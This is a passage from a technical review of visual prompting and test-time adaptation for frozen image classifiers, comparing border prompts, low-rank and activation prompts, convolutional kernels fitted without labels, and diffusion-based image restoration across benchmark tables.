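| SVHN (house numbers) | 5.1% | 88.4% | 65.4% | 95.7% |
| CLEVR (counting objects) | 20.2% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 94.4% |
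| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 40.0% | 96.4% | 95.3% | 97.9% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 60.0% | 60.6% | 75.0% | 64.0% |
| Flowers102 | 61.9% | 70.3% | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| Food101 | 79.8% | 78.9% | 84.6% | 80.5% |
| OxfordPets | 85.9% | 85.0% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Average of 12 | 54.2% | 78.2% | 83.1% | 86.9% |

The border improved on zero-shot CLIP by 24 points on average, but the first three datasets in the table and RESISC45, another satellite set, account for 84% of the total gain. On the other eight datasets, the border added 5.6 points on average, and it slightly lowered accuracy on food and pets. It beat the linear probe on SVHN, CLEVR and EuroSAT but trailed it by an average of 11 points on the remaining nine.

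The border did badly on models other than CLIP. Bahng and colleagues tried it on a ResNeXt pre-trained on Instagram photographs, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k (BiT-M) and a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ordinary ImageNet. The border averaged 26% to 33%, while the linear probe averaged about 72%. The arbitrary mapping probably accounts for much of the gap, since a linear probe learns its own head and needs no such mapping. All three models scored below 3% with the border on SUN397, where 397 kinds of scene had to be matched to unrelated objects.

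### Three shifts from WILDS

To test distribution shift, Bahng and colleagues used three datasets from the WILDS benchmark of Koh and colleagues. The training and test images came from different camera traps in one dataset, different regions and years in another, and different hospitals in the third.

| CLIP ViT-B/32, shifted test images | iWildCam (animals) | FMoW (land use) | Camelyon17 (tumours) | Average |
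|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 14.1% | 13.5% | 52.7% | 26.8% |
| Border | 51.7% | 32.9% | 89.8% | 58.1% |
| Linear probe | 66.7% | 36.3% | 84.9% | 62.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 54.9% | 46.6% | 83.3% | 61.6% |

The border more than doubled CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, but it had the highest accuracy of the methods only on Camelyon17. On the other two datasets it averaged 42.3%, about 9 points below the linear probe and 8 below full fine-tuning.

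Camelyon17 is also the least trustworthy of the three for ranking methods. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Large differences remained even after averaging each model over ten training runs. Bahng and colleagues give one figure per method and no measure of variation, so a lead of 5 or 6 points could easily be luck. The task may also suit a simple prompt unusually well. *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting* (2024), which learns prompts only by querying the model, speculates that Camelyon17 has a low intrinsic dimensionality.

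A better pixel prompt can score higher. *Unleashing the Power of Visual Prompting At the Pixel Level* (2022) reports an average score on WILDS 3.7 points above a linear probe and 0.7 above full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore beat the probe by 3 points in that study, but it lost to the probe by 1 point in Bahng and colleagues' study. The 0.7-point lead over fine-tuning is weak evidence for prompting, because the gap between these baselines differs by 4 points across the two papers.

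### Whether frozen weights protect against spurious cues

Bahng and colleagues suggest that the border holds up under distribution shift because the model's weights stay frozen. They argue that the model therefore keeps its general knowledge and is less likely to overfit to spurious cues, which are features that predict the label only in the training images, such as a hospital's particular shade of stain.

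If freezing the weights were what mattered, the border and the linear probe should both beat full fine-tuning under shift, and they should do so on other models too. The appendix to the paper contains the figures needed to check. These are averages over the same three shifted test sets:

| Pre-trained model | Border | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 58.1% | 62.6% | 61.6% |
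| ResNeXt, Instagram | 51.1% | 54.7% | 65.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21k | 49.2% | 55.7% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 49.7% | 60.5% | 65.6% |

On every model except CLIP, full fine-tuning beats the probe by 5 to 11 points and the border by 14 to 16. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation, at least as a general rule. Most of the evidence against it comes from FMoW, where fine-tuning beat both frozen methods on all four models. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite on FMoW, but they used features pre-trained on satellite images. Keeping the old features seems to help when they already suit the task.

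The results on Camelyon17 fit the explanation better, since the border beat full fine-tuning on three of the four models. But it beat the linear probe on only two, and the differences were as large as 10 points in either direction, so there is no clear ranking.

The argument also has a gap, because freezing the weights preserves any spurious features the model already has. A prompt fitted to labelled images from three hospitals can learn to exploit those features, just as a linear head can. To show that a border resists this, one would compare how much accuracy each method loses between familiar and new hospitals. Bahng and colleagues report accuracy only on the shifted images, so a method's score depends on both its resistance to shift and how well it learned the task.

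### Whether the border makes images look familiar

They also suggest that the border makes unfamiliar images look more like the pre-training data. CLIP's training images aren't public, so they used ImageNet as a stand-in and measured each dataset's distance from it with the FID score, which compares the feature statistics of two image collections. The border generally helped most on the datasets furthest from ImageNet, such as SVHN and CLEVR.

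This evidence is weaker than it looks. The distances were measured on the original images, without the border, so the experiment leaves open whether the border brings anything closer to ImageNet. CLIP also had the most room to improve on the most distant datasets. On SVHN it scored 5.1%, worse than guessing among ten digits, yet a linear probe on the same frozen features scored 65.4%. The features therefore held a good deal of information that CLIP's sentence vectors did not capture, and part of the border's gain may come from aligning image vectors with sentence vectors. The border must also have improved the features, because it beat the probe by 23 points.

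Another of their experiments fits the alignment account better. They tried different sentence templates on EuroSAT, and the border helped more when the template was poor. Only the text changed, so the satellite images were equally unfamiliar each time.

Elsayed and colleagues had already tested a version of the familiarity idea on ordinary classifiers by shuffling the pixels of the handwritten digits so they no longer looked like anything. All six networks still scored about 97%. No border can unscramble those pixels, so reprogramming doesn't require a familiar-looking input. Pre-training does matter, though. With random weights, five of the six networks scored below 50% on the unshuffled digits. The researchers note that this may be because untrained weights are badly scaled, which makes the optimisation harder.

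Digits are an easy task, and CLIP is a different kind of model, so the familiarity account could still be partly right for CLIP. So far, though, the evidence for it is a correlation that has at least one other explanation.

### What the border costs

The learned border takes up about 280 kB at 32 bits per number. Applying it takes one addition per affected pixel and requires no access to the model's weights or features. Bahng and colleagues imagine a pedestrian wearing a prompt to be more visible to cars, without access to the cars' vision systems, but they did not test this.

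Training takes much more compute. It ran for 1,000 passes through each dataset, which for Camelyon17 means processing about 302 million images, counting repeats. Each one needs a forward pass through CLIP and a gradient carried back to the pixels, so training the border normally requires the full model, even if using it doesn't. As with token prompts, having few trained parameters does little to reduce the memory needed for activations.

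### A different prompt for every image

Bahng and colleagues also found that the border gained more on datasets whose images look alike. One fixed pattern may be too blunt for a varied collection. Loedeman, Stol and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Generation Networks for Input-Space Adaptation of Frozen Vision Transformers*, therefore trained a small convolutional network $g$ to produce new prompts for each image $I$:

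$$\hat{h} = \mathrm{softmax}(g(I))\, L.$$

Here $L$ is a library of 256 learned vectors, and each of the 16 prompts is a weighted average of them. CLIP receives the prompts as extra tokens alongside the image patches.

On the same 12 datasets, this averaged 86.9%, equal to full fine-tuning and 8.7 points above the border. It trains about a million parameters per dataset, about 15 times as many as the border. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy came from combining the small network with CLIP, rather than from the network classifying the images alone. The network scored 63.7% by itself, CLIP scored 63.1% zero-shot, and the two together reached 79.3%.

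Tailoring the prompts to each image accounts for only part of the improvement. Loedeman and colleagues scored 72.1% on CIFAR-100 and 69.6% on SUN397 with token prompts that were the same for every image. Per-image prompts from a comparable setup raised these scores to 77.9% and 70.6%. The border scored 60.6% on SUN397, so nine of the ten points gained there came from using extra tokens instead of border pixels, and one came from adapting the tokens to each image.

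Adding extra tokens normally requires access to the network, but Loedeman and colleagues avoid this at the time of use by converting each prompt token into pixels. The patch encoder is linear, so they subtract the position vector from the token and multiply by the pseudo-inverse of the encoder's matrix. This gives a 32-by-32 patch of pixels that the encoder will turn back into the token. The user attaches these patches to the bottom of the image before sending it. The method only works if the service accepts a taller image and doesn't resize it or clip unusual pixel values.

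To measure robustness, they trained on ImageNet and tested on its variants. Per-image prompts scored 62.5% on ImageNet-R and 22.8% on ImageNet-A, far above a linear probe's 38.1% and 10.6%. On ImageNet-Sketch the two were nearly equal, at 36.5% and 36.1%. The comparison favors the prompts, though, because they kept CLIP's text-based head while the probe trained a new one. Tsai and colleagues' error rates for unadapted CLIP ViT-B/32 correspond to accuracies of 67.9% on ImageNet-R and 39.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the prompts seem to have reduced CLIP's robustness, though less than the probe did. The two studies may have used different sentence templates, which could account for a few points of the difference.

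### Low-rank prompts

Jin and colleagues attribute the border's weakness to its shape, which leaves the middle of the image unchanged. They first tried covering the whole image, and found that repeating one learned patch everywhere worked better than learning each patch separately. This suggested that the patches should share information, so their method, LoR-VP, uses a low-rank product, as LoRA does. For each colour channel, the prompt is $BA$, where $B$ is 224 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 224. The prompt changes every pixel but has only $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 224 \cdot 4 = 5{,}376$ parameters, a thirteenth as many as the border.

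LoR-VP also trains faster than AutoVP, an earlier method that puts learned pixels around a resized image. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, LoR-VP took 20 passes through the data and half an hour, while AutoVP took 100 passes and 2.6 hours.

But LoR-VP also trains a new linear head, so the user again needs the model's features. Jin and colleagues separated the prompt's contribution from the head's on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images. The version of LoR-VP without a trained head uses the frequency-based mapping.

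| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Head only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 65.2% | 68.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 36.1% | 41.8% | 82.8% | 84.4% |
| Swin-B, a hierarchical transformer | 80.6% | 82.2% | 86.5% | 88.3% |

Once the head is trained, the prompt adds 1.7 to 3.1 points. That is a real gain for 5,376 parameters, but most of the improvement comes from training the head.

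The robustness results follow the same pattern. Jin and colleagues trained on ImageNet with a Swin-B and tested on ImageNet-R, Sketch, A and V2. LoR-VP averaged 48.4% on the four shifted sets, compared with 47.7% for a linear probe. Its lead on ordinary ImageNet was 0.5 points, so the prompt made the model slightly better overall but gave no special protection against shift. Jin and colleagues emphasise LoR-VP's lead of about 10 points over AutoVP. But AutoVP was also 5 points worse on ordinary ImageNet, which they attribute to its difficulty in learning a mapping from 21,841 old classes to 1,000 new ones.

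### Prompts on activations

The remaining possibility is that pixels are the wrong place for a prompt. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a learned array to the activations after layer $l$ of a frozen network:

$$z^{(l)} \to z^{(l)} + \delta^{(l)}.$$

Setting $l = 0$ gives an ordinary visual prompt, so they could move the prompt through the network and watch the accuracy change. They trained a new linear head in every case. The averages over 19 datasets were:

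| Method | ResNet-101 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 75.8% | 85.2% |
| Pixel prompt | 76.0% | 87.5% |
| Activation prompt | 80.5% | 89.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 91.7% | 92.3% |

On ResNet-101, the pixel prompt added almost nothing to the linear probe, while the activation prompt added nearly 5 points. Both had 0.12 million trained parameters, so the difference came from where the prompt was placed. On CLIP ViT-B/32, the activation prompt beat the pixel prompt on all seven datasets tested, by 0.9 to 6.9 points.

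The best layer for the prompt depends on the architecture. ResNets did best with it near the end, and vision transformers did best with it near the beginning, around the third block. Zhang and colleagues think prompts work best where the features describe the whole image. Early convolutional layers respond to local colour and texture, and only later layers respond to objects and scenes, whereas a transformer can combine distant patches from the start. In ViT-L/16, the average distance over which tokens attend to one another falls through roughly the first 12 layers, and the benefit of a prompt falls in a similar way.

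They support this with a theorem about a two-layer transformer with one attention head. Each image has $P$ patches, and only one determines the label. The number of training images needed to learn the task perfectly is proportional to $P$ for a prompt at the first layer and to $P^2 \log P$ for a prompt at the second.

The proof relies on strong assumptions about the pre-trained weights and compares two positions inside a transformer. It helps to explain why an early layer is better than a late one, but not why the third block is better than the pixels, which come earlier still. Zhang and colleagues explain the latter more informally, arguing that raw pixels are full of background clutter while intermediate features already capture much of what distinguishes the classes.

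Activation prompts did not beat training the normalisation layers in the smaller networks ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a prompt mostly steers what a model has already learned and adds little new knowledge. That would also explain why the activation prompt on ViT-L/16 scored 20 points lower than full fine-tuning at recognising car models. Nearly all their tests use images from the training distribution, so it is still unclear whether activation prompts do better than a border under distribution shift. Activation prompts also need access to the network's internals at every prediction, which the border was meant to avoid.

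## A small convolution kernel fitted to test images without labels

Bahng and colleagues learned their border from labelled images of the new task. But fog may obscure a road sign without warning, when nobody has labelled any foggy images. Tsai and colleagues designed the convolutional visual prompt (CVP) for this situation. Like the border, it keeps the classifier frozen, but the prompt is fitted during use with a self-supervised loss, which can be calculated without labels. CVP also replaces the border's tens of thousands of adjustable pixel values with a convolution kernel of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 numbers.

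### A loss that needs no labels

The loss comes from contrastive learning. The computer makes a few altered copies of each image by cropping, flipping and rotating it at random. A small network on top of the frozen classifier's features turns each copy into a vector $z$. For two copies $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\cos(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

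averaged over all such pairs. The sum runs over the other copies in the batch, including copies of other images, and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low when copies of one image have similar vectors and copies of different images do not.

Suppose $\tau = 0.5$ and the sum covers one matching copy and three from other images. If the cosine similarity is 0.9 for the match and 0.1 for each of the others, the loss is 0.47. If a corruption brings the similarities closer together, to 0.6 and 0.4, the loss rises to 1.10.

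Tsai and colleagues train the small network once, before use, to match copies of clean images. Its training data include none of the features that fog or noise produces, so its loss rises on corrupted images. The average loss on clean CIFAR-10 images was 1.26. Under Gaussian noise it was 1.9 at severity 1, 2.5 at severity 3 and 3.3 at severity 5. Fitting the kernel lowered these values to 1.6, 2.1 and 2.6, still well above the value for clean images.

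The loss is only a rough guide to the classifier's errors, so lowering it does not necessarily raise accuracy. Within each corruption reported, the loss rises with severity, as errors generally do. But it can rank different corruptions in the wrong order. Snow produced a higher loss than Gaussian noise at all three severities, yet the unadapted classifier was right on 71% of snowy images and only 20% of noisy ones.

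Training the small network also requires clean images like those the classifier learned from, so a hospital with only the downloaded model could not train the network on its own.

### How the kernel is fitted

A convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, and the kernel $k$ holds the weights. CVP adds the result to the original image with strength $\lambda$:

$$x' = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{conv}(x, k).$$

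For each batch of test images, usually 16, the procedure is:

1. Set $k$ to a standard sharpening kernel or to random numbers.
2. Calculate the contrastive loss on the unfiltered images.
3. Filter the images, calculate the loss again, and change $k$ and $\lambda$ by a small gradient step that lowers it. Do this one to five times.
4. If the final loss is higher than the loss on the unfiltered images, go back to the initial kernel.
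5. Filter the images with the chosen kernel and classify them.

The safeguard in step 4 restores the initial kernel, not the original image, so the classifier always receives a filtered image, even when fitting has failed. The filter is never faint, because $\lambda$ is at least 0.5. The paper gives its range as 0.5 to 3 for CIFAR-10-C and 0.5 to 1 for ImageNet, but the appendix swaps the two ranges.

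Each step needs a gradient that passes back through the frozen classifier to the pixels, so CVP requires access to the model's weights even though it doesn't change them. A border that has already been trained can be applied without that access.

### Sharpening a blurred edge

The 3-by-3 sharpening kernel is

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 5 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It multiplies each pixel by five and subtracts the four pixels next to it. Take a blurred vertical edge between a dark area and a light one, in which every row of pixels is the same:

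| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row, $x$ | 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| After the convolution | 20 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| $x + 0.5\,\mathrm{conv}(x,k)$ | 30 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 90 |

For the second pixel, the convolution gives $5 \cdot 20 - 20 - 40 - 20 - 20 = 0$, where the last two 20s are the pixels above and below. The filter has raised the contrast everywhere, but most at the edge. In the final row, the step from the second pixel to the fourth has doubled from 40 to 80, while the difference between the outermost pixels, which lie in flat areas, has grown only from 40 to 60.

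The same thing is easier to see in terms of frequencies. Ignoring the image's borders, this filter multiplies a wave with frequencies $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ in the two directions by

$$1 + \lambda\,(5 - 2\cos\omega_1 - 2\cos\omega_2).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the filter multiplies flat areas by 1.5 and the finest checkerboard pattern by 5.5. Blur weakens fine detail, so the filter can partly reverse blur, but it cannot restore detail that the blur has removed completely.

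Noise, by contrast, adds fine detail that was not in the picture. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the sharpening filter makes Gaussian noise about 2.4 times stronger relative to the broad light and dark areas, so it would probably hurt performance on noisy images.

### The shortcut problem

A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values, and so does a pixel prompt that covers it. A 3-by-3 kernel has 9 values, or 27 with a separate kernel for each colour, which is less than 1% as many. For ImageNet images, the prompt has 150,528 values and the kernel has 25 or 75.

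Tsai and colleagues argue that the free prompt has too many values for this kind of fitting. The contrastive loss falls when copies of one image become easier to match and different images become easier to tell apart. Fitting thousands of free values can probably achieve this in many ways that have nothing to do with whether the picture shows a cat or a lorry. These are shortcuts, which lower the loss without improving the classifier.

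Tsai and colleagues compared the kernel with an additive prompt that Mao and colleagues had designed to undo attacks, fitted with the same contrastive loss. On CIFAR-10-C, the prompt reduced the error of the small WideResNet18 only from 58.24% to 57.94%. On ImageNet-R, it raised a ResNet-50's error by 5 points. These prompts could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. When Tsai and colleagues removed that limit and ran up to 30 steps on images with Gaussian noise, the loss fell a long way but accuracy still did not improve. With the kernel, the loss fell smoothly and accuracy gradually rose.

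Low-rank pixel prompts lie between these extremes. Like LoR-VP, they add a pattern that is a product of thin matrices, but Tsai and colleagues fitted it to unlabelled test images. At rank 3, which takes 585 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, the prompt reduced the error to 54.86%, compared with 52.37% for the best kernel. As the rank rose from 3 to 31, the contrastive loss kept falling, but the prompt moved further from the pattern that would have cancelled the corruption. This is direct evidence that the prompt lowered the loss through a shortcut.

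With labels, the free prompt does better than the kernel:

| WideResNet18, error on CIFAR-10-C | Free pixel prompt | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted with the contrastive loss | 57.95% | 52.37% |
| Fitted with true labels | 42.02% | 49.59% |

The free prompt also scored higher than the kernel on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch when both were fitted with labels. It is evidently flexible enough to help, but minimising the contrastive loss gives it poor values. However, Tsai and colleagues fitted both prompts to the labels of each test batch and apparently scored them on the same images. A prompt with thousands of adjustable values and only 16 labels to match can push the model's predictions towards those labels, much as an adversarial attack pushes a prediction away from the correct label. The figures therefore show how well each prompt can fit known labels, and they probably overstate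 how well either would do on new images.

### Gains on corruptions, drawings and CLIP

The table gives the best of the kernel settings for each test. Tsai and colleagues tried both starting kernels, and on ImageNet both sizes.

| Test set | Model | No adaptation | Best kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (error) | WideResNet18 | 58.24% | 52.37% |
| CIFAR-10-C (error) | ResNet-26 | 62.12% | 59.32% |
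| CIFAR-10-C (error) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 58.39% | 57.79% |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | ResNet-50 | 76.87 | 75.34 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 77.93 | 76.67 |
| ImageNet-R (error) | ResNet-50 | 63.83% | 63.06% |
| ImageNet-R (error) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 32.09% | 30.43% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (error) | ResNet-50 | 75.90% | 75.30% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (error) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 60.55% | 59.43% |
| ImageNet-A (error) | ResNet-50 | 100% | 98.4% |

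The improvement of "up to 5.87%" in the abstract is for one network on one dataset. Elsewhere the gains are between 0.6 and 2.8 points. The ImageNet-A result means little because that score could only improve. For CLIP, the 5-by-5 kernel with a random start was best on every dataset, with small but consistent gains of 0.6 to 1.7 points.

Most of the benefit came at low severities. WideResNet18's error fell by 8.4 points at severity 1 and by 3.4 at severity 5.

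The choice of loss also matters. On ImageNet-C, the contrastive loss raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 38.1% to 39.3%. A loss based on predicting an image's rotation raised it only to 38.3%. A masked autoencoder's loss, which measures how well the model reconstructs hidden parts of an image, raised it to 40.8%. Switching from the contrastive loss to the masked autoencoder's therefore added 1.5 points, more than the 1.2 points gained by adding the contrastive kernel.

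Fitting a 3-by-3 kernel for five steps took 0.67 seconds per batch, or about 0.04 seconds per image if the batch had the usual 16 images. A 5-by-5 kernel took almost the same time, and a 7-by-7 kernel took 1.24 seconds. Larger kernels were slower still and no more accurate, and accuracy dropped at 25 by 25.

### How much the fitting contributes

The appendix reports the errors on CIFAR-10-C when the initial kernel is applied and never updated. Without a kernel, WideResNet18 has an error of 58.24%.

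| Starting kernel | Before updates | After updates |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | 54.25% | 53.67% |
| Random | 53.77% | 52.37% |

Before any fitting, the sharpening kernel provides 4.0 of the 4.6 points gained, and the random kernel provides 4.5 of the 5.9. So about three-quarters or more of the improvement comes from filtering the image with an unfitted kernel. This also weakens the comparison with low-rank prompts, because the fitted rank-3 prompt, at 54.86%, did slightly worse than the unfitted sharpening kernel.

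Additional update steps can raise accuracy more on some corruptions than on others. On images with Gaussian noise at severity 1, accuracy rose from 51.1% after one step to 56.1% after five and 59.6% after twenty, but twenty steps took 2.57 seconds per batch.

The gains also vary a great deal between corruptions:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | No kernel | Sharpening, no updates | Random start, updated |
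|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 71.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| Contrast | 58.4% | 67.7% | 70.2% |
| Fog | 45.7% | 50.1% | 51.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.9% | 23.1% | 26.3% |
| Snow | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| JPEG compression | 45.1% | 44.0% | 43.4% |

One would expect a sharpening filter that also raises contrast to help with blur, low contrast and fog. It is surprising that it also helps with noise, since sharpening makes noise stronger.

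Tsai and colleagues attribute the kernel's gains to the regular structure of many distribution shifts, which a convolution can model and partly reverse. Their measurements of the images only partly support this. At severity 1, adaptation brought the images' statistics closer to those of clean images for eight corruptions and moved them further away for seven. Structural similarity, which compares each image with its clean original, improved for noise but barely changed for zoom blur, where accuracy rose most. The kernel also raised accuracy from 62.0% to 63.6% on images of birds cut out and pasted onto forest backgrounds, a shift that no small filter can undo.

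Another explanation is that the filter compensates for outdated batch-normalisation statistics. Blur, fog and low contrast probably weaken the activations, and a filter that raises contrast would strengthen them again. This would explain why WideResNet18, which stores such statistics, gains so much more on CIFAR-10-C than CLIP, which stores none. It would also explain why the kernel adds only 1.1 points once the statistics have been re-estimated. It does not obviously explain the gain on noise. Multiplying every pixel by a constant, without convolution, would be a simple test.

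### Comparison with methods that change the model

Tsai and colleagues report 52.37% error on CIFAR-10-C with CVP, compared with 69.33% with fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning updated all the weights on each batch of 16 unlabelled images using the contrastive loss, then restored the original weights before the next batch, unlike the supervised full fine-tuning in earlier sections. It raised error by 11 points compared with no adaptation. Applying the same loss to only the batch-normalisation layers gave 62.65% error, also worse than no adaptation.

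These baselines show that the contrastive loss misleads a flexible model as well as a flexible prompt. They are poor evidence that changing the input is better than changing the model, because established methods for changing the model do much better:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C (error) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R (error) | ImageNet-Sketch (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel alone | 52.37% | 75.34 | 63.06% | 75.30% |
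| MEMO | 56.14% | 73.45 | 60.73% | 73.43% |
| MEMO and kernel | 54.84% | 72.02 | 60.23% | 72.67% |
| Re-estimated statistics | 38.51% | 76.20 | 67.29% | 77.98% |
| Re-estimated statistics and kernel | 37.39% | 76.16 | 67.21% | 77.92% |
| TENT | 38.52% | 70.45 | 58.45% | 73.88% |
| TENT and kernel | 36.69% | 70.34 | 58.42% | 73.83% |

On CIFAR-10-C, re-estimating the statistics works far better than the kernel and requires no gradients, extra network or clean images. TENT beats the kernel on all four sets.

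Tsai and colleagues emphasise that the kernel complements these methods, and it lowered the error in every combination in the table. With TENT, the gain was 1.8 points on CIFAR-10-C but about a tenth of a point or less on the ImageNet sets, which is too small to matter without a measure of variation. With MEMO, the gains were 0.5 to 1.4 points, but on CIFAR-10-C the combination did worse than the kernel alone. The kernel did not help test-time training, whose error was 52.92% by itself and 53.07% with the kernel.

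The case for changing the input is stronger when batches are small or mixed. Tsai and colleagues ran a version of TENT that restores the original weights after every batch. Other versions keep their updates, so errors can build up. In *FoCTTA* (2025), a version that keeps its updates had 25.6% error with batches of 128 images but 62.2% with batches of 16, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted network. With batches of two images, Tsai and colleagues' kernel reached 71.5% accuracy on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, while label-free fine-tuning reached 37.0%.

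How well a method works also depends on the kind of shift. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that methods which adapt CLIP's normalisation layers do much better on corruptions than on natural shifts, where other methods outperform them. Scores on noise and blur are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method to handle drawings or new objects.

### Prompts that act on frequencies

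A small kernel can change the strength of different frequencies only in a smooth, limited way. A later group of methods sets these strengths directly. *Multi-Scale Global-Instance Prompt Tuning for Continual Test-time Adaptation in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) splits each image into the amplitudes of its waves, which record how strong they are, and their phases, which record where they lie. It then multiplies the low-frequency amplitudes by a learned array $P$:

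$$\hat{x} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(P \odot \mathcal{F}^{M}(x),\ \mathcal{F}^{P}(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{M}$ gives the amplitudes, $\mathcal{F}^{P}$ the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns both back into an image. High frequencies keep a multiplier of one. All the values in $P$ start at one as well, so the image is unchanged until fitting begins. This differs from CVP, whose starting kernel already alters the picture.

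The reasoning is that low-frequency amplitudes carry much of an image's style, such as the look of a particular scanner, while the phases preserve the outlines of organs. The loss also differs, comparing the means and standard deviations of the test image's features with those stored in the batch-normalisation layers. The prompt changes the image until they match. This is in effect the reverse of batch-normalisation re-estimation, which adjusts the statistics to fit the test images. The method needs no contrastive network, but it works only with models that store such statistics.

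Xiao and colleagues list further variants, including OT-VP, which learns one prompt for a whole new domain by bringing that domain's feature distribution closer to the original domain's. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Lens, a method that adjusts the camera's sensor settings to suit the model before the picture is taken.

### Restoring the image with a diffusion model

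A more ambitious approach redraws the whole image with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. A model trained only on clean photographs should move a damaged image closer to a clean one.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, built diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA) on this idea. The method first adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to the test image $x_0$:

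$$x_N = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_N}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_N}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_N$ shrinks as the number of steps $N$ grows, so more steps mean more noise and less of the original image. The diffusion model then removes the noise in $N$ steps. There must be enough noise to remove the corruption, but too much also destroys the object. To keep the object, each denoising step also nudges a low-resolution version of the result toward that of the test image. Finally, the frozen classifier labels both the original and the restored image, and DDA averages the two predictions in case the restoration has made things worse.

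At severity 5 of ImageNet-C, DDA raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 29.7%, compared with 24.7% for MEMO. The gain was 7 points for a small Swin transformer and about 4 for ConvNeXt-B, a larger convolutional network. DDA did worst on fog and contrast changes. Using the restored image alone caused large drops in accuracy on these corruptions, which the averaging prevented. The coarse matching may partly explain the weak results, because it is designed to keep coarse features of the picture, and fog is one of them. On a second set of corruptions, chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, DDA still helped the ResNet-50 but slightly lowered the accuracy of the two newer networks tested.

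DDA adapts each image separately, so the rest of the batch doesn't affect its results. Changing the input this way was more reliable than changing the model, but not always more accurate. When Gao and colleagues mixed all 15 corruptions together, re-estimating the statistics reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% without adaptation to 10.3%, while DDA stayed at 29.7%. TENT's accuracy fell to 3% or less on every network tested when each batch held one image. With mixed, shuffled batches of 64, however, TENT reached 51.9% on a small ConvNeXt, compared with 44.2% for DDA.

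DDA's main drawback is time. It took 13.5 seconds per image on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, compared with 0.7 for MEMO. DDA would need nearly eight days to process the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for one corruption at one severity. A faster sampling method cut the time to 2.4 seconds per image but lowered accuracy to 27.0%.

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GDA*, later tried to extend restoration to drawings and paintings. This paper has the same first author as CVP. GDA guides each diffusion step with three losses. One is MEMO's entropy loss. Another uses CLIP to make the picture look more like a real photograph, and the last keeps each patch similar to the same patch in the original. The paper also compares a diffusion model with a kernel, a free prompt and changes to the model, all on the same ResNet-50:

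| Method | Average accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.2% |
| Free pixel prompt | 37.3% |
| Re-estimated statistics | 39.0% |
| 3-by-3 kernel | 39.3% |
| MEMO | 41.4% |
| GDA | 41.7% |
| TENT | 43.9% |

GDA's lead over the kernel came mainly from noise (37.0% to 31.6%) and weather (46.5% to 42.3%). The kernel was slightly better on digital corruptions such as pixelation. GDA took 3.5 seconds per image and the kernel took 0.04, though the timings may come from different hardware and image sizes. TENT was the most accurate, even with batches of 16.

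GDA improved accuracy on drawings more than the kernel had, raising the ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-R from 37.0% to 44.5%. But GDA uses a CLIP ViT-B/16 to guide the restoration, and in the same experiments a CLIP-B/16 classifier scored 72.7% on these images without adaptation. An engineer who has CLIP available for guidance would get higher accuracy by classifying the images with it. GDA also improved CLIP's own accuracy, from 72.7% to 76.5% on ImageNet-R and from 50.7% to 55.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, which is the more useful result.

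*Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reduces computation by working on a compressed version of the image and using only four passes through the diffusion network. It reports running 100 times as fast as an earlier diffusion method and three times as fast as a method that updates the model using altered copies of the image. To reach this speed, it trains the editor on pairs of clean and artificially corrupted images. This gives up an advantage of DDA, which needed no guess about what kinds of damage to expect.

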